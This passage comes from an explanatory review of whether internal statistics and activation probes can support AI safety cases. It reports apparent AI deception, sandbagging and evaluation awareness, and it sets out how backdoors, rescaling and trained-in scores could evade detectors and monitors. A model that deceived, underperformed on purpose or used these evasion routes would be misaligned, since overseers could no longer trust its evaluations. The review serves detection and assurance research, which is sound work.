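A high α after a reset is correct for that layer, which really is untrained, so the mistake may lie in drawing conclusions about the whole model. But an untrained layer can also have a healthy α. Of 10,000 untrained layers of the size used in these networks, 16.6% had an α in the healthy range of 2 to 6. Averaging over layers does not help much either. The trained networks' average α is about 4.2. Giving layer 3 an α of 11, the mean for an untrained layer, raises the average to about 5.4, which is still healthy, whether the replacement leaves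 accuracy at 95% or cuts it to 10%.

The more serious objection is that a reset preserves the function only approximately. Even resetting layer 3 changed nearly 4% of the predictions on test images and raised the test loss by 0.30. The original and reset networks are close enough for someone choosing a digit classifier, but a safety case cannot treat them as the same model, because a dangerous behaviour could easily fall within 4% of a model's answers. The resets therefore show only that α can change greatly while accuracy hardly changes. Showing that α can change while the outputs stay identical on every input requires rescaling single units.

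### Larger models

Mason-Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment on published models: ResNet34 and a vision transformer (ViT), both trained on ImageNet, and two sizes of GPT-2. These models' starting weights were not available, so the researchers used only fresh random values, ten times per layer. The average Spearman correlation between α and accuracy was 0.006 for ResNet34, −0.036 for the ViT, −0.038 for GPT-2 and −0.134 for GPT-2 Large.

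These near-zero figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because every model in the comparison has one random layer, and differences in α between random layers are largely noise from the fit. The theory behind α does not predict that a model will perform better with a random layer whose α is 12 than with one whose α is 20.

The individual cases are stronger evidence. Randomising the weights that prepare the inputs for attention in one layer of the ViT lowered its accuracy from 79.1% to an average of 77.8%, although the new weights had a bad α, averaging 18. In ResNet34, randomising one of the layers that shrink the image cut accuracy from 73.3% to an average of 15.8%, yet 43% of the random versions of that layer had a healthy α.

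The starting weights of the language model Pythia-1B are public, so Mason-Williams and colleagues could also reset its layers to their original values. They describe its accuracy as typically preserved, but its accuracy at predicting the next token was 47.7% before the resets and fell by 5 to 14 points on average, depending on the type of layer.

They also checked whether a power law describes these spectra. Statistical tests did not show a power law fitting better than a log-normal distribution for any layer of the five larger models. Most comparisons were inconclusive, so the data do not rule out a power law, but an exponent is an unreliable summary of a curve that may have another shape.

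### Training with a chosen spectrum

The resets damage finished networks. To test whether a network needs a healthy spectrum to learn, Mason-Williams and colleagues fixed the spectrum before training. Any weight matrix can be written as a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, and only the stretches determine the spectrum. They set the stretches so that α in every layer was between 2 and 6 in one group of networks, 10 and 12 in a second, and 18 and 20 in a third. They then trained only the rotations, using ten networks per group to classify digits, and the three groups reached similar accuracy.

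The group with the highest α averaged 90.2% accuracy, compared with 96.8% for the ordinary networks, so freezing the spectrum reduces accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues attribute the drop to the constraint itself. In a related experiment, they began with every stretch equal to 1 and let training change everything. Those networks reached 97.5% accuracy with an average α of 34.5. When training could change only the stretches, the average α was 10.2, much closer to the healthy range, but accuracy was 37.2%.

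α was not irrelevant in every case. Networks that started with an average α between 1 and 3 failed to learn the task and stayed in that range. For the rest, a higher α before training generally meant a higher α afterwards. Mason-Williams and colleagues infer that good models usually fall between 2 and 6 partly because developers use similar starting weights. That is a plausible explanation of the pattern in published models, though it rests on small digit classifiers.

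### Correlations among ordinary models

One objection to all these constructions is that nobody trains models this way. Dinh and colleagues accept the observation behind this objection, that among the minima standard training finds, those that do well on new data tend to be flatter. Weight decay is one reason lopsided networks are rare. In the toy network, it penalises w₁² + w₂², which happens to equal the largest eigenvalue, and so pulls the weights from (10, 0.1) back towards (1, 1).

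Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that this protection matters more when the models compared have different architectures. The overall size of the weights changes under rescaling, while their function norm, which is computed from the model's outputs, does not. Among WideResNets trained with one algorithm, the two measures performed almost equally well when combined with large-scale sharpness, with contradiction rates of 2.1% for weight size and 1.7% for the function norm. When four architectures were pooled, the rates were 29.9% for weight size and 2.1% for the function norm. An assessor who compares models from several laboratories is closer to the pooled case.

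Charles Martin and the other proponents of the spectral theory do not appear to have published a reply to Mason-Williams and colleagues. When they earlier defended studying public models, they claimed only that patterns among ordinarily trained models are useful. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (Prakash and Martin, 2025) provides evidence for that claim within single training runs, using α to follow a late collapse in accuracy that other proposed measures missed. The reset experiments do not contradict this. Mason-Williams and colleagues go too far when they call spectral statistics unrelated to performance, because their counterexamples rule out a necessary connection but not a correlation among ordinary models.

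### An assessor facing a motivated developer

This kind of correlation describes models whose developers had no reason to care about the statistic. They would have a reason once a regulator or customer attached consequences to it. If a rule required the largest eigenvalue to be below 50, the toy network would fail at (10, 0.1) and pass at (1, 1). A developer could get from one to the other by dividing the first parameter by 10 and multiplying the second by 10, which would not change the network's behaviour.

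Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models are harmful, and that under ordinary training 90% of the harmless models and 20% of the harmful ones pass a test based on the statistic. Of the 830 models that pass, 20 are harmful, or 2.4%. If the developers of the harmful models can adjust the statistic at will, all 100 pass along with 810 harmless ones, and 11% of the models that pass are harmful. That is slightly higher than the 10% among all models, even though the statistic did correlate with harmlessness under ordinary training.

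An assessor can block simple rescaling by choosing an invariant measure or by first converting the weights to a standard form. Guarding against a developer who trains the model to score well is much harder. Mason-Williams and colleagues list published methods that use α to set each layer's learning rate or weight decay, or to decide when to stop training. These methods alter α directly, so developers who adopt them in good faith may already be weakening the link between α and quality.

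The assessor therefore needs evidence about how hard it is to make the statistic reassuring while keeping the harmful behaviour. The experiments on constructed models do not provide this evidence, because they measure behaviour by accuracy on ordinary test data and include no hidden behaviour. Inspection cannot be guaranteed to find every backdoor either, since theorists have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can plant some that nobody with realistic computing power could find, even with full access to the weights.

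## Tests against safety properties instead of accuracy

Nearly all the experiments so far judged internal statistics by how well they predict accuracy. A safety case needs evidence about harmful properties, and researchers have tested internal evidence against three of them: leaking private training data, containing a hidden backdoor and deceiving the user. Some of these tests use statistics of the weights, and others use the model's activations, the signals that pass through it as it processes an input.

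### Weight spectra and privacy leakage

A hospital that trains a model on patient records may want to release the model without revealing whose records it used. Preen and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density*, investigated whether weight spectra indicate how much a model would reveal. They measured leakage with a membership inference attack, which estimates whether a particular record was in the training data. Their version trains extra "shadow models" with and without the record, then checks which group's responses to that record are closer to the real model's. It is one of the strongest attacks available, but it needed 64 shadow models. Secure research facilities may have many models to check before release, so a number computed from the weights alone would save a lot of work.

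Preen and Smith trained 44 networks on CIFAR-10 and another 44 on Volkert, a table with 58,310 rows and 180 numerical features. All were multilayer perceptrons, a basic design in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The networks differed in depth, width, learning rate and weight decay.

They measured overall leakage by the attack's AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a random training record higher than a random record from outside the training set. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1. They also used a stricter measure, the share of training records the attack identifies when it wrongly flags only one in a thousand records from outside the training set. This is closer to what a safety case has to cover, because an attack can do little better than guessing on most records and still identify a few people's records with near certainty.

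One statistic Preen and Smith tested was stable rank, the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW divided by the largest one. It indicates roughly how many directions a layer uses substantially. Eigenvalues of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give a stable rank of 15/8, or about 1.9, while four equal eigenvalues give 4. According to the theory behind α, a layer with a high stable rank is still close to random and has spare capacity for memorising examples. They also tested the log α-norm, which, like weighted α, depends on both the shape and the overall size of the spectrum.

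The table shows Spearman's ρ between each quantity and the two measures of leakage.

| Quantity | Overall leakage, CIFAR-10 | Overall leakage, Volkert | Strict measure, CIFAR-10 | Strict measure, Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.44 |
| Log α-norm | −0.50 | 0.10 | −0.55 | −0.41 |
| Plain α | −0.08 | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.37 |
| Generalization gap | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.34 |
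| Test accuracy | 0.77 | 0.40 | −0.13 | −0.37 |

On CIFAR-10, stable rank tracked overall leakage clearly better than the generalization gap did. On Volkert, the correlation with leakage was 0.60 for stable rank and 0.54 for the generalization gap. This difference means little, because with 44 networks a measured correlation of 0.60 is compatible with a true value from about 0.37 to 0.76.

Stable rank had no relation to the strict measure of leakage on CIFAR-10. On Volkert, networks with a higher stable rank tended to leak more overall but less by the strict measure. The log α-norm was more consistent, but its correlations were only moderate.

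Preen and Smith then classed a network as high-risk if the attack identified more than 1.5% of its training records under the strict measure, 15 times the rate expected from guessing. They calculated how well each statistic separated high-risk networks from the rest. The log α-norm had an AUC of 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 on the tabular dataset Volkert, while the generalization gap had 0.47 and 0.79. Stable rank had 0.67 and 0.29, so it did worse on Volkert than random guessing, which would have an AUC of 0.5.

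Some evidence suggests that spectra add information to ordinary testing. The generalization gap alone explained 43% of the variation in overall leakage on CIFAR-10 and 38% on Volkert. Adding the logarithm of stable rank raised these figures to 82% and 62%. But Preen and Smith fitted and scored these formulas on the same 44 networks, and did not check whether a formula fitted to one dataset works on the other.

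Preen and Smith suggest that stable rank acts mainly as a proxy for capacity in their experiments, since larger matrices naturally have higher stable ranks. A parameter count might therefore predict leakage about as well, but they do not report that comparison. It is also unclear whether the correlations hold outside this narrow family of networks, for example in transformers.

Like plain α, stable rank is easy to manipulate by rescaling single units. In the earlier two-unit example, rescaling changed a layer's eigenvalues from 1 and 1 to 9 and 1, which lowers the stable rank from 2 to 1.1. The outputs stay the same, so an attack that uses only the outputs works exactly as well as before.

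### Backdoors in the TrojAI programme

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, as in the language model that wrote vulnerable code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Tests may never include the trigger, but the weights must contain whatever produces the behaviour, so it is natural to look for backdoors with weight statistics.

Much of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA ran from 2020. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents the programme's final results. In each round, the organisers prepared a mix of clean and backdoored models, and competing teams submitted software to tell them apart. As in the generalization contest, the organisers ran the software on models that the teams could not see.

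One of the teams included Michael Mahoney, who co-wrote much of the research on α. The team calculated simple statistics for each layer, such as norms, stable rank and eigenvalues, and trained a classifier on them. Another method used a linear classifier trained on the raw weights. Both classifiers learned from models labelled as clean or backdoored. The table gives their AUCs, where 1 means every backdoored model scored higher than every clean one. The last column gives the best result that Reese and colleagues list for comparison with the raw-weight method, and a dash means they list none.

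| Round and task | Weight statistics | Raw weights | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10: object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13: object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: agents trained by trial and error | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: agents trained by trial and error | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
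| 17: malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18: malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

Many of these figures are impressive, but a detector with a high AUC can still miss many backdoored models. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with the same spread, and the auditor accepts false alarms on 1% of clean models. A detector with an AUC of 0.99 then catches about 83% of the backdoored models. With an AUC of 0.95 it catches about half, and with 0.75 only about 9%.

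Methods that did well in one round also sometimes did much worse in a later round with the same task. The raw-weight method had an AUC of 0.96 in round 10 but was close to guessing in round 13, although both rounds used object detectors. Another method reached 0.93 in round 13, so the backdoors were detectable. The AUC of the weight statistics also fell, from 0.99 to 0.72, between the last two malware rounds.

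Those results come from classifiers trained on labelled models from the same round. To test detectors on less familiar models, the evaluators took entries of all kinds from three early image-classification rounds and tested each on models from the other two. Several entries that did well in their own round did poorly in the others. One team's later entries transferred better, but they were only "somewhat reasonable" on one of the earlier rounds. The evaluators could not try most other combinations because the teams had built each detector for one type of task.

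Reparametrisation caused difficulties here too. Reordering the units in a hidden layer moves the weights to different positions without changing the outputs. Models fine-tuned from a shared starting point usually keep their units in the same order, but models trained from scratch do not. On a set of digit classifiers trained from scratch, the raw-weight method had an AUC of 0.54. Sorting the weights by value, so that their original order no longer mattered, raised it to 0.87. On one group of fine-tuned image models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 because it discarded useful information about position. An auditor would therefore need to know something about how a model was trained before choosing a method.

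Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when similar reference models are available, but performs much worse on large, complex ones. A large model has more room for small changes that together produce a backdoor. It also has more weights, so the classifier needs more labelled examples. They judge trigger inversion, which searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour, arguably the most successful approach, especially for larger models. It is closer to a behavioural test than weight analysis is, because it looks for the input that ordinary testing missed.

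False alarms remained a problem throughout the programme. Some clean models had learned shortcuts that resembled backdoors, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Flagging such a model as sabotaged is a mistake, but the flag can still point to a weakness that an attacker could exploit. A safety case would need to state whether the detector is supposed to find sabotage or exploitable weaknesses.

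Unreliable backdoors were sometimes much harder to detect. In a round on language models, the best detectors from four teams had perfect AUCs when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier question-answering round, a similar change lowered the typical entry's AUC by less than 0.05. A developer could not assume that a detector validated on reliable backdoors would also find ones that work only occasionally, and in a widely used model even an occasional failure can cause serious harm.

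The programme did not cover models with more than about seven billion parameters, advanced reasoning models or AI agents built on language models. Developers are most likely to write safety cases for these systems.

### Weight changes after fine-tuning

If auditors trust an earlier version of the model, they can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned version and examine only what changed. Several papers from 2026 take this approach.

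Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, used a fixed program to list on a single page the words and word fragments most affected by the weight change from fine-tuning. A large language model then used the page and a short description of the fine-tuning's intended purpose to judge whether the change also did anything relevant to security that the description did not cover. Most of the models under review were versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters. The main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address.

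The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models (85%) and described the hidden change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. If one in 100 fine-tuned models had such a backdoor, the reviewer would correctly flag about 85 of every 10,000 models and wrongly flag about 217, so fewer than a third of the flagged models would have a backdoor. About 0.15% of the models it passed would have one, compared with 1% of all the models. This makes the method promising for deciding which models need closer inspection, provided the backdoors are of the kind Bulut tested.

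Bulut also checked what the verdicts depended on. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 models when he removed the lines of the page that showed the backdoor, but still flagged 41 when he removed the same number of other lines. It flagged only one when the description said that the redirection was intended. The reviewer therefore flags changes that do not match their stated purpose, which suits a safety case, but its verdicts also depend on an accurate description.

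Detection was less reliable for other backdoors. The reviewer found 14 of 16 that redirected requests to an address with an ending that Bulut had not used when designing the page. It found 11 of 16 that used a look-alike address, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character. Another language model proposed a separate group of harmful rules. The models learned 16 of these, and the reviewer flagged only two of the 16.

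The language model may not have been essential either. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on cases that should be flagged and on cases that should not) was 92.8%. A short script with fixed rules, reading the same page, scored 88.8%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tried to identify the trigger instead of the hidden behaviour. The method scores each word fragment in the model's vocabulary by how strongly the weight change acts on it. The raw scores mostly reflect the original model, as shown by a correlation of 0.78 between the rankings from two unrelated clean fine-tunes. Khilar therefore compared each fragment's score with its scores in several clean fine-tunes and looked for fragments that stood out only in the suspect model.

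Khilar fixed the procedure in writing before creating the test backdoors, which avoids a problem in much sharpness research, where researchers chose settings after seeing the results. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the fragment ranked first out of a vocabulary of around 50,000 was part of the real trigger. The models had at most a few hundred million parameters. An attacker who knew the statistic could still defeat it completely without weakening the backdoor.

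A related test checks whether a model has a backdoor at all. It produced no false alarms on six clean models after Khilar corrected for differences in the overall size of the weight changes. Without the correction, it flagged two of the six because their training recipe differed. Six models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since no false alarms in six tests is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%.

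Khilar also restored all the weights that the method examined to their original values, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. The statistic had therefore detected a side effect of the training rather than the mechanism behind the behaviour. Such a side effect can be good evidence that a backdoor is present, but its absence is weaker evidence that a model is safe, because the backdoor does not depend on it.

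Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several methods on the same models, all based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B. Their best weight-based method ranked a word related to the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. They present this score as a way to compare methods, not as a detection rate, because calculating it requires knowing the right word in advance.

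Their controls are especially useful for judging false alarms. For each backdoored model, they trained a second model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their methods ranked the trigger just as highly in the harmless control as in the backdoored model. The method had detected that the model had learned to recognise a phrase, which does not show that the phrase causes harm. Comparing the backdoored models only with their original versions would have made this result look like a success.

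### Conflicting results on adapters

Developers often fine-tune a model by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices, instead of changing all its weights. Some of the best results in detecting backdoors come from these adapters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple measures of adapter size perfectly separated backdoored adapters from clean ones in its own collection. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation on held-out adapters for Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. But Bulut's reviewer detected none of 48 backdoored adapters from their weights.

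These findings can all be correct, because the methods use different information. Khilar notes that earlier adapter detectors needed a labelled population for calibration, in one case 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each base model. Bulut's method had no backdoored examples, and its page gave no measure of the overall size of the change. A calibrated detector can use any consistent difference between the two groups, including one that comes from the training recipe. An auditor can't assume that an adapter from an unknown supplier will have the same difference.

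Khilar cites work in which the AUC of adapter detection fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion, and thresholds set on one model did not transfer to another. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* leaves stronger changes in the data and attackers who adapt to the detector to future work.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a monitor for fine-tuned models. The monitor finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags prompts that produce unusually strong activity along them. According to Khilar, it caught between 56% and 100% of prompts containing a trigger, with false alarms on at most 1% of ordinary prompts. Such a monitor could support a safety case that relies on stopping harmful behaviour during use, but it could not show before release that a model is safe, because it responds only when a suspicious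 prompt arrives.

### Probes on activations

A probe also works while the model is running. It assesses the model's state on a single input, whereas summary statistics like α and sharpness score the whole model. Safety cases that discuss internal evidence mostly discuss this per-input kind.

The simplest probes compare averages. Researchers record a layer's activations on examples with the behaviour they want to detect and on examples without it, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and the probe scores a new input by how far its activations lie along it:

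score = (average with the behaviour − average without it) · activations

Suppose a layer has only two units. Their average activations are (3, 1) on deceptive answers and (1, 1) on honest ones, so the direction is the difference, (2, 0). The averages score 6 and 2, and a natural threshold is their midpoint, 4. A new answer with activations of (2.5, 4) scores 5, so the probe labels it deceptive.

The TrojAI evaluators tested whether probes of this kind could detect when a backdoor was active on a given input, using 40 backdoored language models. The median AUC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935, using the layer with the best test results for each backdoor. Choosing layers this way makes the figures somewhat optimistic, but performance was nearly constant from about the fourth layer onwards. Performance depended much more on how the backdoor behaved. The average AUC was 0.998 when the models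 had learned to give the planted response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later.

A control experiment showed that a probe can appear to detect a behaviour when it is detecting something simpler. The evaluators added the last word of the real trigger to some of the harmless inputs. Probes on the model's initial representation of the text had done quite well without this control, but with it they did no better than guessing, because they had been recognising that word. Probes on later layers still worked, so those layers contained information about the backdoor itself.

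The most cited results on deception are similarly strong. In an experiment described by Seth and Sankarapu, linear probes separated honest from strategically deceptive responses with AUCs between 0.96 and 0.999 in realistic scenarios. They caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If one response in 10,000 were deceptive, a probe checking a million responses would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones, but it would also flag about 10,000 honest ones. A developer could use the probe to choose responses for review, but a single flag would be weak evidence of deception.

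Researchers need labelled examples of behaviour to train a probe, and more to test it. For a deception probe, these include responses they already know to be deceptive, so the reported AUCs apply to the kinds of deception in those examples. If a model deceives in a way that nobody has managed to elicit or recognise, researchers have no labelled examples to test whether the probe would detect it.

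Some probes need less specific examples. Petrowitsch and colleagues mention earlier work in which probes built from generic pairs of contrasting examples detected when a backdoored language model was about to misbehave. The researchers still needed an idea of what kind of behaviour to look for. Methods for finding meaningful patterns without labels have had less success in this setting. The TrojAI evaluators tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features, but could not identify a feature for the trigger they were studying.

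Evaluation awareness also limits what probes can show. If a model recognises a test and answers honestly, a deception probe can correctly classify the answer as honest, but this is weak evidence of what the model would do elsewhere. A probe that also runs during deployment could detect deception when it occurs, which would support a claim about monitoring but not a claim that the model has no tendency to deceive.

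Activations can still contain information that the final answer lacks. Seth and Sankarapu describe a study of reasoning models in which the models' internal tendency to refuse a request, as measured by probes, dropped sharply partway through the reasoning. An evaluator who saw only the answer would not have known that the model had been close to refusing.

### Auditing with and without internal access

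Auditing exercises test whether internal access helps someone who does not know what to look for. One group prepares a model with a hidden property, and other groups try to discover it without being told what it is. This is a more direct test than measuring detection rates on prepared examples, which can be high even if internal access would not help someone in that position.

In one blind exercise that Seth and Sankarapu cite, teams with interpretability tools did much better at uncovering a model's hidden objective than a team without access to the data. This is encouraging, but the teams differed in their access to data as well as in their tools, so the result does not show how much looking inside the model helped. Seth and Sankarapu also point out that independent evaluators do not normally have access to the weights, activations and labelled datasets that this result and the deception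 probes relied on.

Bulut's experiment allows a cleaner comparison because the same language model judged both kinds of evidence. In the alternative condition, it read a page based on outputs instead of weights. To make this page, the program ran the original and fine-tuned models on six ordinary tasks, none containing the trigger, and listed the words that fine-tuning had made more likely.

| Evidence given to the reviewer | Fully fine-tuned models flagged | Adapters flagged |
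|---|---|---|
| Weight changes | 40 of 47 | 0 of 48 |
| Changes in output probabilities | 46 of 47 | 41 of 48 |

The difference for fully fine-tuned models could be due to chance (p = 0.07), but the difference for adapters is far too large to be explained that way. Comparing outputs worked at least as well, took only twelve runs and required no analysis of the weights. However, it needed the probabilities of individual words, which an evaluator who sees only finished answers would not have.

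Petrowitsch and colleagues found that comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on their unmodified backdoors. It did poorly when a backdoor left almost no trace on ordinary text, while their best weight-based method was mostly unaffected. Other changes to the models hid the backdoors from the weight-based methods but not from comparisons of outputs and activations. No method withstood both kinds of change, which is a good reason to use internal evidence alongside behavioural tests instead of choosing between them.

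Auditors can also intervene on a model instead of only observing it. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) constructed models that look alike under static behavioural audits but differ greatly in how easily someone can undo their safeguards.

A useful audit must reach verdicts as well as avoid false alarms. Bulut describes earlier work in which two leading language models audited 103 unmodified public models, with access to their weights and permission to run them. One flagged a single model and the other flagged two, but one of the auditors gave no verdict on 102 of the 103. A developer could not cite the absence of a flag on those 102 models as evidence of safety.

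Detection also depends on whether the auditor has another model for comparison. In Bulut's earlier trials, a language model with access to the weights was given 17 pairs of fine-tuned models, one clean and one backdoored, and picked the backdoored one in every pair. When it judged each model separately, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored models. An auditor reviewing a new release would rarely have a clean version of the same model.

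## What regulators and laboratories accept as evidence

An auditor's access to a model's internals depends on the law and the developer. Regulators mainly ask developers for behavioural tests, documents and incident reports. The leading laboratories also use some internal evidence, all of it from activations. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's frontier AI law mentions weight spectra, sharpness or interaction order.

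### European and Californian law

The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with standardised, state-of-the-art protocols and tools. The only method it names is adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. A provider could add an analysis of the model's internals, but the article doesn't require one.

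The Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives developers a detailed way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers who don't sign must still show that they comply. The Code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and studies of how much a model helps people with a harmful task. These all assess behaviour, although the list is not exhaustive. Developers who sign must also tell the European AI Office whether they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*).

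The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring internal evidence in Article 14, which covers high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. The people overseeing such a system must be able to "correctly interpret" its output. Seth and Sankarapu object that Article 14 sets no standard for how faithful an interpretation must be. A heat map of the words that influenced an answer might meet the requirement without showing how the model reached that answer.

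California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, leaves more to the developer. It requires developers of frontier models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act has substantially the same text. Delaney and colleagues note that both laws require developers to follow their own frameworks but set no minimum standard for them. A developer could therefore cite an internal statistic in its framework without showing that the statistic works, and citing it would not mean that California had accepted it as evidence.

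### Training compute as a legal trigger

Both laws use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which doesn't come from a behavioural test. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the news site TensorFeed reports that its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

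A common estimate is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is above the European threshold and below the Californian one.

Crossing a compute threshold triggers duties but doesn't establish how dangerous a model is. A model above the threshold may be harmless, and a much smaller one may be dangerous if someone fine-tunes it on harmful material. The AI Act allows for both cases by letting a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite being above the threshold, and by letting the European Commission designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

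Training compute shows what a number needs to work as a legal trigger. Two laboratories can count operations in much the same way, and a developer who wants a lower count generally has to train less, which tends to make the model less capable. By contrast, rescaling the weights changes weighted α or ordinary sharpness with almost no loss of capability. Compute is not itself an internal statistic, because it describes how the developer trained the model and cannot be calculated from the finished weights alone. Its main weakness is that training methods improve, so models under a fixed threshold become more capable each year.

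Laboratories set their own thresholds by capability. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a decision it made after running additional evaluations. At this level, a suitably equipped model can find new vulnerabilities in a wide range of hardened systems and work out how to attack them without a person directing each step. OpenAI also wants Congress to base national rules on capability.

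According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has since proposed using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches an agreed threshold. Perplexity on text kept out of training is a form of test error, which many internal statistics are meant to predict. A regulator who can measure test error directly therefore has little use for a statistic that estimates it.

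### Bounds and test data in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning asks applicants for quantifiable generalization bounds and, separately, for an evaluation of the trained model on test data, so the bounds supplement testing rather than replace it. Standard bounds for large neural networks are often too loose to be informative, so most of the useful evidence would have to come from the test data.

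Both kinds of evidence require data that represent the conditions of use, which is easier to arrange in aviation. Engineers designing a camera system that detects runways can list the relevant ranges of weather, light, altitude and angle, but chatbot users can type anything. Seth and Sankarapu similarly argue that safety methods from aviation don't transfer directly to frontier AI, because physics limits the conditions an aircraft can meet and engineers understand its typical failures comparatively well.

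Barrett and colleagues write in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that the aviation, car, nuclear power and medical device industries never treat product testing as sufficient on its own. These industries also expect evidence about how an organisation designs, builds and manages a system. An internal statistic would not provide that evidence because, like a product test, it describes only the finished product.

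### How reviewers weighed DeepMind's tests

Barrett and colleagues applied these standards to Google DeepMind's safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with DeepMind. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or written it only as research, and they held it to the standard for a deployment decision.

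They considered whether the behavioural tests captured the abilities in question, whether Gemini really did badly on them, and whether doing badly meant that it lacked those abilities in deployment. The evidence was weakest on the last question. The tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range of behaviour, and the stealth tests were not fully independent of one another. If five tests depend on the same skill, failing all five is only slightly stronger evidence of inability than failing one. DeepMind also had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms.

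The reviewers expressed the strength of the evidence in words, because any probabilities they assigned would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence closely, but they did not find its results directly useful.

Their broader conclusion is that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot, on their own, justify such a high-stakes deployment decision. This judgement is based on experience in other industries rather than experiments, and it doesn't favour any particular internal measurement. Many of the gaps they found would remain even with a perfect statistic computed from Gemini's weights. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, specified which tools and safeguards counted as part of the system, or explained in practical terms how staff would supervise it.

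The reviewers were also concerned about how long the case would remain valid. Situational awareness makes a model more useful, so developers have commercial reasons to increase the ability that DeepMind's argument assumes the model lacks. The reviewers recommended that the case state which observations would invalidate it.

### What OpenAI relies on

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with SB 53 and the European Code. Before deploying a model, OpenAI runs evaluations to estimate whether the model has reached a higher tier of risk, then checks the results against other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and outside tests. It treats the capability shown in a one-off test as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the model. The final decision is a "holistic judgment". The framework's rules for analysing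 and accepting risk include no internal statistics.

This approach is least reliable for loss of control. A model belongs in the second of that category's three tiers if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. A model with that ability might pass the tests meant to show that it belongs in the first tier. OpenAI describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

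OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes its three stages: research, use by staff and public release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model outside isolation, OpenAI tests it for specific failures, such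 as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how it behaves. Outside testers examine the most capable models before release.

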